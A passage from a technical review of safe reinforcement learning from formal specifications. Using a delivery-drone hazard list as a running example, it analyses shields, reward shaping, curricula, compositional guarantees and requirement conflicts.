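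Alshiekh and colleagues suggest punishing the agent for each action the shield replaces, so that it learns to avoid violations the shield prevented. They still advise keeping the shield on, since the final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid every unsafe action. The punishment can also worsen performance. In one of their grid worlds, agents trained with the punishment settled on a longer path than the best shielded agent trained without it.

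Training in simulation moves the violations out of the real world, but it also relies on a model. A simulator has to reproduce roughly how often gusts occur, because the agent learns from averages. A worst-case shield's model only has to include which gusts are possible, and it can leave out everything that doesn't affect the hazard.

### Matching the method to the hazard

STPA's distinction between hazards and unsafe control actions helps with the choice. An unsafe control action concerns a command, which the drone can always give or withhold. For H2, a block needs only the three-state monitor and a reliable detector for *clear*, because the drone can keep hold of its parcel in any wind. For the strict H3, the shield can wait until the monitor has counted nine steps since the warning and then permit only actions that head for base. The loose H3 has no bad prefix, so a shield has nothing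 to block until somebody sets a deadline. Two blocks may also conflict, for example if a wall stands between the drone and its base.

H1 concerns a state of the world, so preventing it requires a reliable worst-case model of braking and wind. If such a model exists, a shield is the only one of these methods that can guarantee H1 never occurs, including during training. If every useful flight carries some risk, a constraint fits better, as long as someone can justify the violation rate it allows and early violations happen in simulation or do little damage. Rewards suit matters of degree, such as passing a wall at 2 m instead of 0.3 m, where the designer is willing to trade distance against time.

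## Why is learning from these rewards slow, and what helps?

An agent learns only from rewards it receives, and a reward computed from a specification may arrive only once in thousands of flights. Researchers have tried four main remedies: reusing each step of experience for every state of the reward machine, adding small rewards for progress, scoring how fully a formula is satisfied, and teaching the task in stages. Reusing experience and adding progress rewards of the right form leave the optimal policies unchanged. Scoring by degree of satisfaction often changes them, and teaching in stages can cause many violations during training.

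### Two kinds of sparsity

A reward is sparse if most runs don't contain it. Suppose the drone gets 1 for a delivery that respects H2 and nothing otherwise. At the start of training it picks actions at random. Say that 1 random flight in 20 shows it the drop zone clear, and that 1 in 50 of those flights then ends with the parcel in the zone. The chance of a reward in any one flight is

$$p = \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

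so the average wait for the first reward is $1/p$, or 1,000 flights. It can easily be longer. The chance of seeing no reward in the first 1,000 flights is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and it takes about 3,000 flights to bring that chance down to 5%. Each further stage multiplies the wait. If the reward also requires a return to base, which 1 in 50 of the successful random flights might manage, the average rises to 50,000 flights, or 10 million steps at 200 steps per flight.

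Toro Icarte and colleagues used a standard algorithm for continuous actions to train a simulated cheetah-like robot that earned 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. After 30 million training steps, which took over three days, the robot still did no better than acting at random.

Penalties for rare hazards are sparse too, and they become sparser as the agent improves. Suppose a flight through an alley has a 0.1% chance of violating H1 and the penalty is 10, so the expected penalty is 0.01 per flight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one violation lowers the Q-table's entry for the alley by 1, which is 100 times the expected penalty. Each safe flight then removes a tenth of the remaining drop. After 50 safe flights only 0.5% of it is left, while the next violation is on average 1,000 flights away. The drone overestimates the risk for a while and then treats the alley as harmless. A lower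 learning rate averages over more flights, but it slows down everything else the drone has to learn.

### Reusing each step for every machine state

The agent doesn't know how the environment works, but the designer wrote the reward machine, so a program can compute what the machine would have done from any of its states. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to get several lessons out of one step:

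1. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the environment moves to $s'$.
2. For every machine state $\bar{u}$, the program computes the reward and next machine state that the label $L(s, a, s')$ would have produced from $\bar{u}$.
3. The agent updates its table once for each of these imagined steps, as if each had happened.

In flight A, the drone sees the zone clear, descends to 2 m and releases the parcel. With the H2 machine from earlier, a learning rate of 0.5 and all entries starting at 0, the release produces three updates.

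| Machine state assumed | Reward | New entry for releasing at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −10 | −5 |
| Satisfied | +1 | 0.5 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 |

With counterfactual updates, the drone learns the penalty for an unchecked release from a flight that broke no rule. Ordinary Q-learning would have made only the "satisfied" update from that flight, so the drone would have needed a flight like B to discover the penalty.

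The method changes only the machine's state, never the label, so it can't add events that didn't happen. A drone that has never come within 0.25 m of an obstacle gets no penalty for H1 from any machine state. The method helps only partly with H3. A step flown at 80% charge can update the entry for "80% charge, warning unanswered for nine steps", but that combination never occurs if the warning sounds only below 20%. A neural network might generalize from that update to lower charges, which a table can't do. If the signal to return were instead a radio message that could come at any time, every step of every flight would help the drone learn to respond to it.

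Counterfactual updates don't change which policies are optimal, because they leave the reward alone and every imagined step has the correct transition probability. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these updates converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The learner must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions another policy chose, so the updates work with Q-learning but not with the popular method PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

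In a grid-world office, agents had to learn four errands without breaking any decorations. Over 60 trials, agents with counterfactual updates quickly learned to do all four optimally, well ahead of plain Q-learning. A cheetah robot trained with these updates to run laps between two markers averaged nine laps per run by the end of training. While heading for one marker, it could also learn about reaching the other by imagining a different machine state. The updates helped much less when the robot had to run to a distant point and was rewarded only on arrival, because imagining a different machine state hardly ever revealed a reward. Some runs on that task succeeded and others didn't.

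The extra computation grows with the number of machine states, because a table-based learner makes one update per machine state at every step. The drone's 72-state machine needs 72 updates per step, and a shared-sink machine for 20 rules like H2 would need about a million.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried a hierarchical version, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It performed best on the distant-point task, because each intermediate marker gave it some reward. But each low-level policy is trained to finish its own part as fast as possible, whatever comes next. On the lap task, the robot ran at full speed into each marker, overshot, and completed only about six laps. The method can settle on a suboptimal policy even in a small environment where the learned values are stored in a table.

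### Paying for progress

The obvious cure for a sparse reward is a bonus for getting partway. The trouble is that an agent may collect the bonus instead of finishing, like the drone that hovers at 10 m because a clear view pays at every step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to extra rewards that lack one particular form. The safe form gives every state $x$ a potential $\Phi(x)$ and pays

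$$\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

for each step. With a reward machine, $x$ is the pair of environment state and machine state. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(x_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$$

In the sum of the extra rewards, part of each term cancels part of the next, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the potential is zero in every final state, the total is $-\Phi(x_0)$. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the extra rewards shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change the policies' ranking.

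For the drone, let the potential be 0.5 while the H2 machine is in "satisfied" and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a flight that ends at the release. In flight A, the clear view adds 0.495 to the reward, the next step subtracts 0.005, and the release subtracts 0.5 from its usual reward of 1. After discounting, these three changes sum to exactly zero. The drone is rewarded early for looking but has no reason to linger, because each step spent hovering with the zone in view now subtracts 0.005.

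The proof requires the potential to be zero when the flight ends. If the program leaves the potential at 0.5 when a 200-step flight runs out of time, a drone that looked and then did nothing keeps a bonus of 0.067. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any extra reward without this form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

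Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any label. They solve it for the value $v(u)$ of each machine state and set $\Phi = -v(u)$. In their example, an agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without breaking a decoration. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the run, where the potential is zero, so the agent receives an extra reward of 0.9 if it doesn't yet have the coffee and 1.0 if it does.

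This apparent reward for the hazard doesn't make the hazard worth choosing, because every option gains the same 1.0. An agent holding the coffee collects 0.1 per step for doing nothing, which adds up to a discounted total of 1.0 over an endless run, and delivering the coffee earns 2.0, so delivery is still better by the same margin. Early in training, though, the agent hasn't learned this, and an immediate 1.0 for breaking something may look like the best option. The opposite sign, $\Phi = v(u)$, would preserve the optimal policies just as well and add a penalty of 0.9 or 1.0 for the same accident, so it seems the better choice for a hazard list.

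Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that starts with the potentials as its initial Q-values makes the same updates as one that starts without them and gets the extra rewards instead. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience later corrects. With the negative sign, untried actions in the coffee example start at −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and at −1 afterwards, so breaking a decoration, which is worth 0, turns out better than the initial estimate, whereas with the positive sign it turns out worse.

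The automatic method can fail because it assumes that any label is available at any time. If delivery ends the drone's run, the method gives "waiting" and "satisfied" the same value in the H2 machine, because a label containing both *clear* and *release* would complete the task at once. The shaping then doesn't encourage the drone to look first, even if it can almost never do both in one step. The designer has to rule that label out or choose the potentials by hand.

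In the experiments, automatic shaping helped ordinary and counterfactual Q-learning in the grid worlds. It didn't help in the continuous environments, and in one of them, a box of moving balls, it made every method worse when agents had to learn several tasks.

### Scoring a formula by degree

Adalat and Belardinelli make the reward denser by replacing true and false with numbers from 0 to 1. In their quantitative version of LTLf, each proposition has a degree of truth. As in STL, "and" and "always" take minimums, while "or" and "eventually" take maximums. "Not" subtracts the degree from 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, the degree of "balanced" falls steadily from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. The monitor stores the running minimums and maximums in registers, updates them at every step, and gives a reward equal to the formula's current value times a weight.

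These monitors grow only linearly with the length of the formula, because the registers store information that an ordinary monitor would keep in its states. But the product process that Adalat and Belardinelli define includes the monitor's state and not the registers. Two drones in the same place can therefore be in the same state but get different rewards because one came close to a wall earlier. Their theorem that the agent needs no further memory holds only if the state also includes the registers.

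They compared the quantitative monitors with true-or-false monitors and with hand-written rewards in 12 standard environments. Each was scored by how much of the task the agent had completed when an episode ended, averaged over training. The quantitative version beat the true-or-false one in 11 environments. The widest gap was on Acrobot, where an agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height. The quantitative version scored 94.77% there, and the true-or-false one scored 4.84%. Part of that gap may come from an extra reward for upward speed, which only the quantitative specification included. In several grid worlds, both monitors used the same true-or-false propositions, so those results are little evidence of whether degrees of truth help. The hand-written rewards scored highest in nine environments, although some of them used information the monitors didn't have.

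Adalat and Belardinelli don't claim that their rewards preserve the optimal policies, and the rewards may fail to do so in at least three ways. Most directly, a distance-based reward can lead an agent into a hazard. On a small grid with a cliff, the tiles with the highest distance-based rewards surrounded the dangerous ones, and the agent wasted its time exploring there. A drone rewarded more for being closer to the drop zone might likewise press up against the wall in its way.

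Another problem is that the monitor gives a reward at every step. The specification for Island Navigation, where an agent must reach a goal without entering the water, gives 100 for staying out of the water, 50 for having reached the goal and −1 for each step. If reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent next to the goal can get 149 once by stepping onto it, or 99 per step by staying off it. With their discount factor of 0.9, staying off it indefinitely is worth about 990. This incentive may be one reason both monitors scored 76% to 77% in Island Navigation, compared with 97% for the hand-written reward.

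The rule for safety formulas can also encourage violations. Once the agent violates one, the monitor cancels all other rewards and gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, at each step for the rest of the run. Suppose the fixed reward is zero and the drone normally receives a time penalty of 1 per step. A lost drone with no prospect of positive rewards can then avoid further penalties by flying too close to a wall. Setting the fixed reward below the worst ordinary reward removes that incentive.

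### Teaching the task in stages

A curriculum starts with easy parts of a task and adds the rest later. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner extract one automatically from a temporal behaviour tree, whose leaves are STL formulas combined by nodes such as "in sequence", "at least $M$ of these at once", "any one of these" and "repeat". Each leaf becomes a stage. A sequence node makes later stages wait for earlier ones, and a node for simultaneous requirements adds a joint stage after its parts. A single policy is trained through all the stages, with rewards based mainly on changes in the robustness of the current stage's formula. The agent moves on when its average robustness over the last 80 episodes exceeds 0.05 or its success rate reaches 80%. After the last stage, it trains on the whole tree.

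The experiments covered six specifications, four in a grid world and two in a continuous arena where the agent steers a point with momentum. Each method had 20 training runs of 2 million steps, with different random seeds. The table shows the average share of test episodes that satisfied the specification. It omits the task of reaching one target on the grid, which every method solved.

| Training reward | Sequence, grid | Repetition, grid | Reach and avoid, grid | Reach, continuous | Reach and avoid, continuous |
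|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree with curriculum | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Robustness shaping, no curriculum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Büchi automaton | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Automaton-based curriculum, true-or-false reward | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward only on completion | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

SPECTRL, an earlier method that trains a separate policy for each subtask, did about as badly as the completion-only reward. For sequences and repetition, robustness shaping alone was enough and the curriculum added nothing. The curriculum helped when the agent had to reach a target and avoid a hazard at the same time, which is the form of "deliver the parcel and obey H1".

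The curriculum accounts for only part of the 0.64. Without it, the same reward still reached 0.37, because it includes a penalty that lasts as long as the violation does, which the plain robustness baseline lacked. With the curriculum but without that penalty, the result was 0.00. The standard errors on 0.64 and 0.37 are about 0.1 each, so the curriculum probably helped, but how much is uncertain. On the grid, the gain from 0.74 to 0.85 is small enough to be due to chance.

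Results also varied widely between runs. Of the 20 runs on the continuous task, eight satisfied the specification in at least 90% of test episodes, ten did so less often, and two never did. Avoiding the hazard was the most common weak point in the 12 weaker runs. A mechanism in the method sends a stalled agent back to practise its weakest part, but it skips safety requirements, so it couldn't directly improve hazard avoidance. Removing the mechanism only lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.60.

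The cancellation proof for shaping requires the extra reward to use the same discount factor as the learner. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner used 0.995 for their learner, PPO, but 1 for the reward. When they changed the reward's factor to match, satisfaction on the continuous task fell from 0.64 to 0.00, possibly because an agent with negative robustness then gets a small positive reward for standing still. With their settings, an agent whose robustness stays at −5 gets 0.125 at every step. Because its discount factors differ, the setting that worked lacks the exact link between return and final robustness that their theorems rely on.

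The earlier stages affect which policy the agent is likely to find, but not which policy is best under the final reward, because the final stage uses the full specification. The agent still isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. Both test domains are also small, and a 64% success rate falls far short of a requirement that a hazard never occur.

### When to introduce the safety rule

Hazard penalties cause a learning problem of their own, because a beginner meets them long before it meets any success. Suppose 30% of the drone's random flights break H1 and 0.1% deliver the parcel. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, the average return of a random flight is

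$$0.001 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 10 \approx -3$$

while staying on the charger returns 0. On average the drone would break H1 about 300 times before its first delivery, and it will probably have learned to stay put well before then. A skilled drone that delivers in 95% of flights and breaks H1 in 0.1% would average 0.94, so the reward does favour flying. The drone just never flies enough to find out. The agents in *NormGym* that spent most of their steps waiting may have fallen into the same trap.

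Krsmanović and Finkbeiner attribute their result on the reach-and-avoid tasks to the order of the stages. The agent first learns to reach the target, so it already has something to gain by moving when the safety requirement is added. A strong penalty then seems to help. On the continuous task, satisfaction rose from 0.20 to 0.72 as they increased the penalty weight tenfold.

The drawback is a period of training in which nothing discourages violations. If the drone needs 3,000 flights to learn deliveries and breaks H1 in 30% of them, it will break H1 on 900 flights. The rate may even rise during this period, since the fastest route could run right along a wall, and the drone would then have to unlearn that route. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner report how often the trained agents satisfied the specification, but not how many violations occurred during training. Their threshold for moving on is also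 loose for a hazard list, because an 80% success rate allows one episode in five to fail.

In a simulator, these violations waste only computing time. On a real drone, a designer with a reliable model of braking and wind could postpone the penalty for H1 but keep a shield active from the first flight. The penalty for H2 doesn't need to be postponed, because blocking an unchecked release doesn't restrict where the drone flies, and counterfactual updates can teach it the penalty from deliveries that followed the rule.

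## Do guarantees survive when requirements are combined?

Guarantees for single requirements carry over to a combination, but they weaken with each requirement added. When one policy must avoid many hazards at once, its total risk is, in the worst case, the sum of the individual risks. When an agent carries out subtasks in sequence, its overall success rate is the product of the subtasks' success rates, provided each subtask starts in a state its policy can handle.

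### Many hazards at once

Suppose a drone has a list of 20 hazards, and its policy violates each of them in at most 1% of flights. If $\varphi_i$ is the formula for entry $i$, the chance that a flight violates at least one entry is

$$P_\pi(\neg\varphi_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg\varphi_{20}) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{20} P_\pi(\neg\varphi_i) \leq 20 \times 1\% = 20\%$$

This is the union bound. It holds because a flight that violates three entries counts once on the left and three times in the sum. The hazards need not be independent. If every entry's rate is exactly 1%, the overall rate is 20% when no flight violates two entries, 18% when the violations are independent, and 1% when the same flights violate all of them. A designer who wants at most 1% overall, without knowing how the violations overlap, can require at most 0.05% for each entry.

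All 20 rates must describe the same policy. Suppose a designer instead trains one policy to obey only H1 and another to obey only H3, and each violates its own entry in at most 1% of flights. The drone follows the H1 policy until the battery warning sounds and the H3 policy afterwards. More than 2% of flights may then violate at least one of the two entries, because the H3 policy never lost reward for flying close to walls. If a building stands between the drone and its base, the drone may fly straight at the building after every warning. Averaging the two policies' commands is no safer, because if one policy passes a pillar on the left and the other passes it on the right, the average flies into it. The designer has to measure the combined controller on every entry before applying the union bound.

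### Skills that include the constraint

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse et al.) describes the same problem for a robot that has learned separate skills for reaching a button, a cylinder and a blue region. If the task is to visit the button and then the cylinder while avoiding blue regions, the robot can't reuse these skills, because each one crosses any blue region in its path. Training a new skill for every combination is impractical, since even three propositions allow 256 conditions to reach and 256 to maintain.

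Their solution is to learn more within each skill. A flag in the state shows whether the robot has entered a blue region since the skill began. The agent learns a separate value for every way a run could end, such as "at the button, flag off" and "at the button, flag on". A program can then combine skills by taking the minimum of two value functions for "and", the maximum for "or", and a difference for "not". This works because the agent has already learned how to reach the button with the flag off. A skill machine has the same states as a reward machine, but assigns each state a combined skill instead of rewards.

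Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment, a policy built this way completes the task if the task is possible and every condition on the machine's transitions can be achieved from every state. The drone example meets neither assumption. A drone flying fast at a wall can no longer avoid *near*, and one that has dropped its only parcel can't deliver it. Hazard lists mostly describe events like these, which the agent can't undo.

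In a grid-world office, the agent learned 11 basic skills in 100,000 steps. With no further training, it combined these skills to perform near-optimally on four tasks, including one that ordinary Q-learning failed to learn in 400,000 steps. In a video game where the agent had to collect some objects and never touch others, the combined skills were close to optimal on average. But on the tasks with the hardest constraints, small errors in individual skills compounded and sometimes led to failure.

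### Subtasks in sequence

SPECTRL is a specification language for tasks with several stages. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give it four constructs:

- **achieve** $b$: reach a state where $b$ is true.
- $\varphi$ **ensuring** $b$: satisfy $\varphi$ while $b$ stays true throughout.
- $\varphi_1;\varphi_2$: satisfy $\varphi_1$, then $\varphi_2$.
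- $\varphi_1$ **or** $\varphi_2$: satisfy either one.

The drone's delivery could be specified as "achieve *clear*; achieve *delivered*; achieve *landed*", with every stage ensuring a distance of at least 0.25 m from obstacles. This version doesn't enforce H2. A drone that drops the parcel before looking at the zone also satisfies the specification, because the parcel is still there after the look. The first stage has to be "achieve *clear* ensuring *holding*", so that the drone holds the parcel until it has seen the zone.

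H3 is harder to write in SPECTRL, which has no construct for "if a warning sounds, then". *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that SPECTRL can express every requirement that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. But the proof works by writing out the accepted traces step by step, and a 200-step flight with five propositions has about $10^{301}$ possible traces.

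The SPECTRL tool compiles a specification into a monitor that also stores numbers, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle so far. It then trains one policy with a separate neural network for each monitor state. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that a run satisfies the specification exactly when some way of assigning monitor states to its steps earns a positive reward. The tool adds rewards for partial progress, which preserve the order of any two runs with different original rewards. This preserves the best policy in a deterministic environment, but when outcomes are random, the added rewards can change how policies rank by average reward.

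The reported success rates were at least 97% on every task, including the longest, which required visiting five points in order while avoiding an obstacle. On the two longest tasks, though, only four of the five training runs came close to 100%.

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) divides the learning problem itself. Its method, DiRL, turns a SPECTRL specification into a graph whose nodes are regions to reach and whose edges are subtasks with safety constraints. DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates the edge's success rate $p_e$ from test runs. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm then chooses a route using $-\log p_e$ as the length of each edge, so the shortest route has the highest product of success rates. For example, a route with three edges at 95% (86% in total) is preferred to one with two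 edges at 90% (81%).

DiRL's guarantee is that the chance of satisfying the specification is at least this product. For five edges at 95%,

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

An overall success rate of 95% would require each of the five edges to succeed about 99% of the time. The true overall rate can be higher than the product of the five edge success rates, because a run that leaves the planned route may still satisfy the specification another way.

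The product counts a late arrival and a collision as the same kind of failure, which is too crude for a hazard list, but a designer can count them separately. If each of the five stages violates H1 in at most 0.1% of attempts, then by the union bound at most 0.5% of flights violate H1, even if only 77% complete the task. The 0.5% bound covers only the five stages, so the drone also needs a safe way to end a flight when a stage fails.

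In a simulated building with 16 rooms, DiRL learned all five specifications, and the number of training steps grew roughly in line with the number of edges. None of the other methods, which included SPECTRL and two based on reward machines, learned any specification beyond the second.

### Where each subtask starts

Multiplying the success rates is valid only if each rate applies to the states in which the previous subtask ends. Suppose the designer trains the drone's descent from a steady hover at 10 m and measures a success rate of 95%. The approach policy is rewarded on arrival, so it arrives at full speed. If the descent then succeeds only 40% of the time, the five-stage total falls from 77% to 33%, although every stage passed its own test.

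DiRL avoids this mismatch by training its policies in order. It runs the policies it has already trained, records the states where they end, and trains the next policy from those states. This requires either a simulator that can restart from any visited state or many extra runs to reach those states again.

Training in order makes the estimates accurate, but the approach policy still isn't rewarded for slowing down before the descent. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) addresses this by letting each policy depend on the subtasks still to come. DiRL also isn't guaranteed to find the best route, because it uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which assumes fixed edge lengths, while an edge's success rate depends on how the agent reached it. DiRL fixes the route in advance, so a drone that reaches a waypoint with little charge left can't switch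 to a shorter way home.

### A guarantee for every starting state

DiRL's success rates are averages over starting states, so an edge with a 95% success rate may fail every time from some of them. A different route that leads to those states would then have no useful guarantee. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) instead requires each subtask's policy to reach one of the subtask's exit states within a time limit, with probability at least $p_c$, from every entry state. The exit states of one subtask must all be entry states of the next. For the drone, the approach might have to end within 2 m of the hover point at less than 1 m/s, and the descent would have to work from any position and speed in that range.

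Neary and colleagues proved that the complete system's probability of success is then at least that of a small model in which each subtask succeeds with probability $p_c$. A program can use this model to set targets before training. For a three-stage task with an overall target of 95%, each stage needs 98.3%. If one stage has reached only 96% when its training budget runs out, the program raises the target for the other two to 99.5% or looks for a route that avoids the weak stage.

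The designer can also reuse a trained subtask elsewhere. In one experiment, the algorithm correctly predicted that a new combination of existing policies would meet its target in an unfamiliar environment, without taking any steps there. But the theorem requires the lowest success rate across all entry states, and Neary and colleagues estimate it from sample runs, which can miss a small group of entry states where the subtask often fails.

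### Several controllers at once

Subtasks may also run in parallel, as when several drones share an airspace. Training each drone on the assumption that its neighbours behave safely makes the safety argument circular. If all the drones behave unsafely, every drone's assumption is false, so each still technically satisfies its conditional guarantee.

*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses induction to avoid circular reasoning about safety requirements. All the controllers start in safe states, and each one guarantees that it will be safe at the next step if its neighbours are safe now. The paper also extends this approach to other requirements that a finite automaton can decide. Each controller learns by playing a game against an opponent that chooses the worst behaviour its neighbours could show without breaking their own guarantees.

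If two controllers achieve probabilities $v_1$ and $v_2$ in these games, the chance that both meet their requirements is at least $v_1 v_2$. Ordinary success rates can't be multiplied in this way, because one drone's mistake may cause the other's, but each rate here already allows for the worst the neighbour may do. The bound shrinks quickly as controllers are added, to about 85% for sixteen controllers at 99% each, and may be far below the true rate.

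In every run, two agents in a small grid world learned to swap places without colliding. Kazemi and colleagues also trained controllers for the heating of 16 rooms, which took 10 minutes on a laptop, and for traffic lights at nine intersections, which took 100 minutes. For each task, they needed to train only one controller and copy it, because the rooms were all alike and so were the intersections. A mixed fleet of drones would need a controller for each type of drone. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) deals with such teams.

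### Specifications that are too coarse to learn

A specification can be correct and still give a learner too little guidance. For example, the region "near the drop zone" may include a walled yard from which the drone can't reach the zone. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which looks for edges of a SPECTRL graph with low success rates and changes them. The table gives results from tests that each isolated one problem.

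| Change | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region | Part of the target is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Enlarge the region to avoid | The shortest route is dangerous | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | The route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| Narrow the starting region | Some starting states are hopeless | 40% | 80% |
| Go through another waypoint | The direct route is blocked | 0% | Not stated |

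Ambadkar and colleagues proved that every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification also satisfies the original one, so AutoSpec never relaxes a safety constraint to make learning easier. Narrowing a subtask's starting region also helps with the transition between subtasks, because the previous policy must end in a state from which the next one can succeed.

The reverse doesn't hold, so a refinement may rule out good behaviour. AutoSpec draws its new regions as convex hulls, shapes without dents that enclose all the recorded points. If the drone has crashed on both sides of a doorway, the hull around the crashes may block the doorway. AutoSpec is supposed to keep a refinement only if the success rate then exceeds a threshold, which should discard such a change. However, the threshold in the experiments was 99%, and some of the reported refinements reached only 75% to 90%, so this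 rule can't have applied throughout.

In randomly generated worlds with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to about 60%, while average computing time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. Each success rate is the product of the success rates on individual edges, not the share of complete runs that succeeded. With another learning method, which spread its exploration over all the edges at once, AutoSpec failed because some edges had no successful runs for it to learn from. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that no refinement method can be both sound and complete, because the general problem is undecidable in continuous environments.

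### When no policy satisfies every entry

Some lists contain conflicting entries. A program can look for purely logical conflicts by combining the monitors and checking whether any trace avoids every violation, but the check has to include the triggers. For example, suppose one entry requires a turn for base at the step after a low-battery warning and another forbids it. A trace with no warning satisfies both, so the program finds the conflict only if it adds the condition $F\,\mathit{low}$, which requires a warning at some point. To find the entries responsible, it can remove entries one at a time, putting one back only if its removal resolves the conflict.

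Other conflicts come from the environment. Staying on the charger satisfies H1, H2 and H3, so the designer has to check them together with the delivery. Suppose the only way to the drop zone is an alley that takes 15 steps to fly through, and that on 2% of flights the warning sounds just after the drone enters it. Turning for base inside the alley brings the drone within 0.25 m of a wall, while flying to the far end misses the 10-step deadline. The drone can deliver and always obey either H1 or H3, but any policy that always attempts the delivery violates one of them on 2% of flights. The designer would not find this conflict by testing each entry separately.

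With a model of the environment, a program can calculate the highest probability of satisfying all the requirements together. If that probability is below 1, no policy always satisfies them. Without a model, a trained policy that meets every requirement shows that they are compatible, but failure to find one may just mean that training was too short. The algorithm by Neary and colleagues reports "infeasible" when its subtasks have used up their training budgets without meeting the target. This result doesn't prove that no suitable policy exists.

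If the conflict is real, the designer has to decide which violation to accept. Suppose the drone in the alley can also try to climb out over the roofs. The climb fails 60% of the time, and a failed climb violates both entries.

| Response to the warning | Violates H1 | Violates H3 | Violates at least one | Average number violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn for base at once | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
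| Fly to the end of the alley | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Climb over the roofs | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |

With ranked objectives, the drone flies to the end of the alley if H1 comes first and turns at once if H3 does. A minimum-violation objective instead gives each entry a weight and minimises the expected total weight of the violated entries. With equal weights, turning and flying on are tied, and climbing is the worst choice. With a weight of 10 for H1 and 1 for H3, the expected totals are 10 for turning, 1 for flying on and 6.6 for climbing. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the whole list climbs, because once it has violated one entry, violating another doesn't lower that probability any further.

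The formulas don't determine which of these choices is right. STPA can help rank the entries, because analysts may rank the losses that the entries are meant to prevent. If a drone that loses power over a street does more harm than one that scrapes a wall, H3 should come first. The safety team can also change the list, for example by extending the deadline in H3 from 10 steps to 20 if the battery lasts long enough after the warning. The drone can then leave the alley before it turns for base.

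## Has the whole path from hazard analysis to training been tried?

No published study appears to have gone from a hazard analysis to formulas, a reward and a trained agent, and then from the agent's behaviour back to a new analysis. Separate studies cover parts of this path. Petzold and von Hanxleden turn a hazard list into formulas, but they generate a controller instead of training an agent. Senczyszyn and colleagues connect a hazard list to a trained agent without formulas. Two driving studies train on formal rules, but take them from traffic law instead of a hazard analysis.

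### A drone without formulas

Senczyszyn and colleagues' RL-STPA adapts STPA to agents controlled by a neural network. Because a trained network has no separate components to show in STPA's control diagram, analysts divide the mission into phases and test the trained policy in each one. They list the unsafe control actions they observe and look for the conditions that cause them. They then either restrict where the agent may operate or change its training, and repeat the tests.

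In the case study, a simulated drone delivers a package in a forest. It must stay below 15 m/s, keep 0.25 m from obstacles and drop the package within 0.5 m of the target. The hazards are breaking the separation limit, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Senczyszyn and colleagues first trained one policy for the whole mission with PPO for 20 million steps, using a reward based on two earlier drone papers. They then split the mission into three parts: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

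They report results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone has to get past a tree to a target on the other side.

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The success rates don't measure compliance with H1, because with one tree and no wind, all 20 flights counted as successes even though the drone broke the separation limit.

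Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, including winds up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is generous for a worst-case method, since the drone came too close to a tree in still air and failed one flight in 20 at 4.5 m/s. Even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

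They attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. In response, they added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They leave the results of this retraining to future work, so there is no evidence yet that feeding the hazards back into training reduced them.

### Joining the two halves

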